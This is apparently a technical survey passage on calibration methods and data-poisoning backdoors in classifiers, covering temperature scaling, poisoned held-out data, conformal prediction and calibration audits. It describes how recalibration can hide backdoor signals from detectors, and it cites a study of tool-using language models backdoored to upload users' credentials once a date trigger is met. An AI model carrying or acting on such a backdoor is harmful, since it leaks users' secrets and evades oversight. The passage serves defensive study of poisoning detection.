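$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

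Here $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $i$. An underconfident network gets a temperature below 1, which spreads the logits apart, and an overconfident one gets a temperature above 1. Some developers minimise ECE instead, which works better according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. If a truck image containing the trigger has a logit of 12 for "deer" and 2 for "truck", the logits become 6 and 1 at $T = 2$, and 24 and 4 at $T = 0.5$, so the prediction is "deer" in each case. Temperature scaling therefore changes neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate, and it doesn't remove the backdoor.

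Temperature scaling can still affect defences that use a fixed confidence threshold. The detector by Hou and colleagues flags images whose average confidence stays above 0.9. If a triggered image gets 98% for "deer" and 2% for "truck", a temperature of 2 lowers the 98% to 87.5%. A defender can recover the original logits only if the temperature is known. A developer can also divide the last layer's weights and biases by the temperature before releasing the model, which leaves no separate temperature to find.

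Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other methods and found that it was often the most effective. Three of the others are common:

- Platt scaling, in its two-class form, turns the logit $z$ into the probability $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The developer fits $a$ and $b$ on held-out data.
- Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence. It then replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin.
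- Isotonic regression also replaces confidence with a step function, but it chooses the bin boundaries from the data and never lets the output fall as the original confidence rises.

With more than two classes, developers often fit these three methods to each class separately and rescale the results to add up to one. This can change the predicted class, so only temperature scaling is certain to leave the attack success rate unchanged.

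### How much one temperature can hide

Suppose a network has missed every trigger at a 10% poisoning rate. It then gives a clean truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "deer". At $T = 0.5$, each probability is squared and then rescaled:

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.988 \qquad\quad \frac{0.1^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.012$$

If the network is right about all such images, the calibration gap on them shrinks from −10 points to −1.2.

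A slightly more realistic example shows how the temperature affects the rest of the test set. Suppose that a network trained on clean data gives its predicted class 95% and a second class 5%, and that these probabilities match how often each class is right. One prediction in ten is "deer", and deer is never the second class. The table compares this network with three others: one trained with label smoothing of 0.1 on ten classes, one that missed every trigger at a 10% poisoning rate and averaged the wrong labels, and one with both problems. Each temperature is the best fit on a large clean held-out set.

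| | Clean | Smoothed | Poisoned | Smoothed and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before scaling, all images (points) | 0 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −16.2 |
| Fitted temperature | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Gap after scaling, all images | 0 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Gap after scaling, images predicted "deer" | 0 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 |
| Gap after scaling, all other predictions | 0 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

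Temperature scaling removes most of the poisoned network's underconfidence, but it makes the network overconfident in its "deer" predictions. Its confidence in those predictions was almost right before scaling (95.5%), and the temperature that corrects the other classes raises it to 98.4%.

These figures are derived and assume the worst case for missed triggers. If the network misses only 20% of triggers, the fitted temperature is 0.89, and the "deer" predictions end up 1.6 points overconfident and the others 0.2 points. With about 1,000 "deer" predictions in a test set of 10,000, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the difference would be barely detectable in one network.

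### What remains visible

The fitted temperature can show a developer how miscalibrated the network was, but in the table poisoning and smoothing lead to almost the same value. Networks trained with strong mixup are also underconfident and need a temperature below 1. In the smoothing experiments described earlier, the best temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 without any poison.

Architecture and weight decay also affect calibration. Guo and colleagues found that making a ResNet deeper or wider substantially increased its ECE on CIFAR-100. Batch normalisation made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. In a 110-layer network, increasing weight decay, which keeps the weights small, continued to improve calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked.

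Even a small detail of the training code can greatly change a model's calibration. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a text classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Normalising the gradient during training raised its mean confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%, while accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.6%. A fitted temperature far from 1 is therefore weak evidence of poisoning on its own.

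Calibration error for each predicted class is a more specific sign of poisoning, because smoothing and mixup tend to lower confidence in every class, whereas missed triggers do not lower it in the target class. But calibration error also varies between classes in clean networks, as Nixon and colleagues showed, so an excess of three points in one class could occur without poisoning.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes, so another trace of poisoning remains at any temperature. If a network has missed triggers, "deer" should be the second most likely class for clean trucks, ships and frogs alike, even if scaling shrinks its probability from 10% to 1%. In a clean network, the second class usually depends on what the image looks like. A defender could therefore count how often each class comes second. This test is an inference from the missed-fraction formula, and some classes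 may often come second for reasons unrelated to poisoning. For example, "cat" attracted many clean images under dropout in a clean network.

Raising the temperature can expose poisoning in a language model in a way that it cannot in a classifier that always reports its top class. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, and a higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models that operate software tools to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They tested a four-billion-parameter model on requests with an earlier date. It made the malicious call in 0.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely word, and in 1.3% at a sampling temperature of 1.2. Extra training by the attacker reduced the 1.3% to about 0.7%, although these two results are within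 each other's margins of error.

All of these signals are easier to interpret alongside a trusted reference model. For example, the fitted temperature of 0.64 in the table looks suspicious only when compared with the 0.73 of a clean network with the same smoothing. Training such a reference requires clean data and the suspect model's exact training recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues use one to audit model weights and conclude that model-hosting sites could do this but ordinary users could not.

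*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a less compute-intensive substitute for a different test. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for a small pattern that sends images to one class, but it can find such patterns in clean models too. On CIFAR-10 it produced one that looked like an airplane, which made the classifier answer "airplane". The proposed remedy is to repair a copy of the suspect model and compare how the pattern affects the model before and after the repair.

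A defender could compare calibration before and after a repair in the same way. However, repairs usually involve more training, which changes confidence by itself. The defender would also have to repair a clean model to measure that effect.

### Recalibration after a direct attack on confidence

The only tests of recalibration on tampered models come from the Temperature Scaling Attack, in which malicious clients in federated learning train at the wrong softmax temperature. Lee and colleagues recalibrated the attacked models with temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. They used 10, 50, 100, 250 or 500 held-out samples and five training temperatures between 0.2 and 5, including 1 (no attack).

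Temperature scaling helped most, but it did not consistently restore the clean model's calibration. The other methods improved only a little with more samples, and in several cases they increased the signed error.

Temperature scaling does not fully undo this attack, even though the attack itself uses temperature. If every client trained at $\tau = 5$, a fitted temperature of 5 would correct an ideal network exactly. But in the attack's threat model, fewer than half of the clients are malicious. One conjecture is that the honest clients counteract the change in the logits, probably by different amounts for different images, so no single temperature can correct them all.

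The small samples also limit how closely any method can match confidence to accuracy, because the accuracy has to be estimated from those samples. On CIFAR-10 the models were about 68% accurate, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 15 percentage points with 10 samples and 2 with 500. Histogram binning is affected most, since a bin with a single sample gets a calibrated confidence of either 0 or 100%.

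The result only partly applies to backdoors. Missed triggers also distort some classes more than others, so a single temperature should again correct average calibration better than calibration within each class. But an ordinary backdoor should cause a much smaller shift than the one these attackers trained for, and a central developer usually has thousands of held-out images.

### When the held-out data is poisoned too

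A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset and sets aside a tenth of it for recalibration will have poison in both parts. If the network has not learned to detect the trigger and has averaged the wrong labels with the correct ones, recalibrating on the held-out part hides the shift completely. At a 10% poisoning rate, 10% of the held-out images that look like ordinary trucks are labeled "deer", and the network gives "deer" a probability of 10%. The network is perfectly calibrated on these labels, with a fitted temperature of 1 and a reported ECE close to zero, but it is still underconfident on clean trucks.

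If the network has memorised the wrong labels, recalibration makes matters worse. Such a network labels about 10% of clean non-target images "deer", so it is right on 90% of them. Its answers agree with the poisoned held-out labels only about 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Fitting the temperature to those labels lowers its confidence to about 82%, so a network that was overconfident on clean images becomes about eight points underconfident. Khan and Misri also fitted their temperatures to corrupted labels.

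*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* measured this effect in networks trained on clean medical images. The thesis replaced 20% of the held-out labels with random wrong ones and then fitted a temperature. The table shows ECE for ResNet-50 networks on correctly labelled test images. The last column uses the formula given earlier to compute the gap each network would have if calibrated to the noisy labels.

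| Images | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no scaling (%) | ECE, clean held-out labels (%) | ECE, noisy held-out labels (%) | Gap if calibrated to noisy labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 11.8 | −12.7 |
| Skin lesions | 91.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 16.5 | −17.9 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 12.9 | −16.8 |

In all three cases, recalibrating on noisy labels was worse than not recalibrating. The fitted temperature rose linearly with the noise level, because each wrong label makes the network look less accurate than it is.

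The thesis corrects the error with a simple idea. Wrong labels do not affect the network's confidence, only its measured accuracy, and nobody needs to know which labels are wrong to correct an average. If $\tilde{A}_m$ is the measured accuracy in confidence bin $m$, $\epsilon$ the noise rate and $K$ the number of classes, the estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat{A}_m = \frac{\tilde{A}_m - \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}}{1 - \epsilon - \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}}$$

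The method then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to $\hat{A}_m$ across the bins. On the same three networks, its ECE was 1.3%, 1.4% and 2.5%, close to the results with clean held-out labels.

The correction also worked on the colon images when the training labels were equally noisy and the noise rate had to be estimated. With 20% noise in both sets, ECE was 12.5% with ordinary temperature scaling and 2.6% with the correction. The correction failed on the full chest X-ray collection, where more than 60% of the images show no disease. With 5% noise, it gave an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary scaling, because the noise estimate was unreliable on unbalanced classes.

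Dirty-label poison moves labels in one direction, towards the target class, which makes correction harder. *LWCal* (2026) tested a loss-weighted recalibration method on tabular data with noisy held-out labels. Under symmetric noise, the method lowered ECE from 0.191 to 0.080 and improved the negative log-likelihood. When the noise only flipped positives to negatives, ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.146 and the negative log-likelihood got worse, from 0.428 to 0.450. One-sided noise changes how common each class appears to be, so the calibrator learns the wrong proportions.

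The version of the thesis's correction for one-sided noise uses a matrix of the probabilities that each true class is given each label. It also assumes that, for a given true class, whether the label is wrong doesn't depend on the prediction. A working trigger breaks this assumption because it causes both the wrong label and the matching prediction.

Suppose a dataset has ten balanced classes and a 10% poisoning rate, and a network recognises every trigger and makes no other mistakes. Its measured accuracy on the poisoned held-out set is 100%, which the correction raises to 109%. The method caps the figure at 100%, so the developer would not see the impossible value. Without the cap, that value would be a clue that the wrong labels are not random.

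### Conformal prediction under poisoning

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whether or not any single confidence value is right. This probability is called the coverage. In the simplest version, the developer runs the finished classifier on held-out images, records the probability it gives to each image's true class, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold. If the classifier gives a clean truck image 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "deer", the set is {truck} at a threshold of 0.3 and {truck, deer} at 0.08.

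The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, provided that the held-out images and the new images come from the same source. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out that an attacker who poisons only the training data therefore can't break it. If poisoning makes the network worse, the threshold drops and the sets grow until coverage is back at 90%. Checking coverage on clean data therefore wouldn't reveal the poisoning, but finding that the sets are larger than a reference model's might.

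The coverage guarantee can fail if an attacker who knows the held-out set trains the network to behave differently on it than on new data. Even when the guarantee holds, an attacker can change the prediction sets for particular inputs, because coverage is an average over all inputs. The guarantee does not apply to images with the trigger, since the held-out data contains nothing like them. A truck image with the trigger that the network classifies as "deer" with 99% confidence would get the prediction set {deer}.

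Poisoned held-out data breaks the coverage guarantee directly. If 20% of the held-out labels are randomly chosen wrong labels and the target is 90% coverage, the threshold has to drop until the prediction sets include about half of those wrong labels. This makes the sets very large, especially when there are many classes.

Scholten and Günnemann propose a method with guarantees against poisoning of both the training data and the held-out data. They split the training data into separate parts, train a network on each and score each class by the share of networks that vote for it. They also split the held-out data, compute a prediction set from each part and keep only the classes that appear in enough of the sets. Each altered sample can then influence only one network or one set. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%. The table's last column gives the share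 of test images for which no such attack could remove a class from the prediction set.

| Data the attacker can alter | Networks | Parts of held-out data | Coverage (%) | Average set size | Altered samples | Sets that cannot lose a class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 1 | 22 | 90.2 | 0.94 | 4 | over 93 |
| Training | 100 | 1 | 90.7 | 3.18 | 4 | over 34 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 92 | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31 |

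The guarantee for training data is far too weak for typical backdoors. A 1% attack on CIFAR-10 alters 500 images, but the method counts each changed image as two alterations, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee against four alterations covers only two triggered images. The protection also limits each of the 100 networks to training on about 500 images and enlarges the prediction sets to three classes on average.

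*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal methods to test whether a dataset contains poisoned data.

### Temperature correction and false robustness

In one documented case, changing the temperature exposed a problem that accuracy had hidden. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input until a classifier gets it wrong. Many attacks measure how each change affects the predicted probability and follow the changes that lower it. If the classifier is almost 100% confident in every prediction, the probability hardly moves and the search stalls.

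Raina and colleagues demonstrated this with their film review classifier by setting the temperature far below 1. The table gives accuracy on clean reviews and under two attacks that replace words and one that alters characters.

| Classifier | Mean confidence (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | DeepWordBug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
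| Very low temperature | 99.98 | 89.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Normalised gradients in training | 99.96 | 88.6 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 59.1 |

The classifier with the low temperature makes the same predictions as the ordinary one but looks about three times as robust. Most of this apparent gain disappeared when the evaluators corrected the temperature before attacking. The classifier with normalised gradients had become overconfident by accident, so its developer could have reported the false robustness in good faith.

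Extreme confidence could also stall backdoor detectors that search for a trigger by watching how the network's outputs respond to small changes, whether or not an attacker planned it. Running the detector at several temperatures would be an easy precaution, although this use is a conjecture. Changing the temperature would not reveal the backdoor by itself.

### Calibration as an audit

Rabanser and colleagues propose auditing a model for the low-confidence bin that their Mirage attack fills with correct predictions. In a network that estimates age from photographs, they lowered confidence on white men, who made up 23% of the data. Accuracy went from 56.9% to 57.0%, but ECE rose from 6.7% to 17.3%, and the calibration error in the targeted bin was 33 points. On census data, where the model predicts income, ECE rose only from 1.1% to 2.3%, but the calibration error in the targeted bin was 9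 points. The auditor should therefore check each bin separately.

Even an honest provider may not want to reveal its model, and a dishonest one could send the auditor false probabilities. The audit solves both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing anything else. The provider first commits to one fixed model, then proves that the probabilities for the auditor's reference images come from that model and that the error in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

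The proof took 0.4 seconds per person on the loan data. For the age network, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four days.

This kind of audit could catch a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the model's behavior on clean inputs. In the worst-case example above, the poisoned network is 9.5 points underconfident on its non-deer predictions before temperature scaling, about as much as the error in the targeted bin on the census data. After scaling, its largest error is 3.4 points, which would probably pass a limit that ordinary networks can meet. The attack on a small group would be harder for a provider to hide, because a temperature that restored confidence for 2% of people would make the model overconfident about everyone else.

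An auditor looking for backdoors should therefore ask for the logits from before recalibration and check the errors by predicted class as well as by bin. A network that recognises nearly all of its triggers could still pass, because the missed-fraction formula predicts almost no shift on clean images. Reference images with the trigger would expose it, with confidence near 100% and accuracy near zero, but an auditor who had the trigger could find the backdoor from the predicted classes alone.
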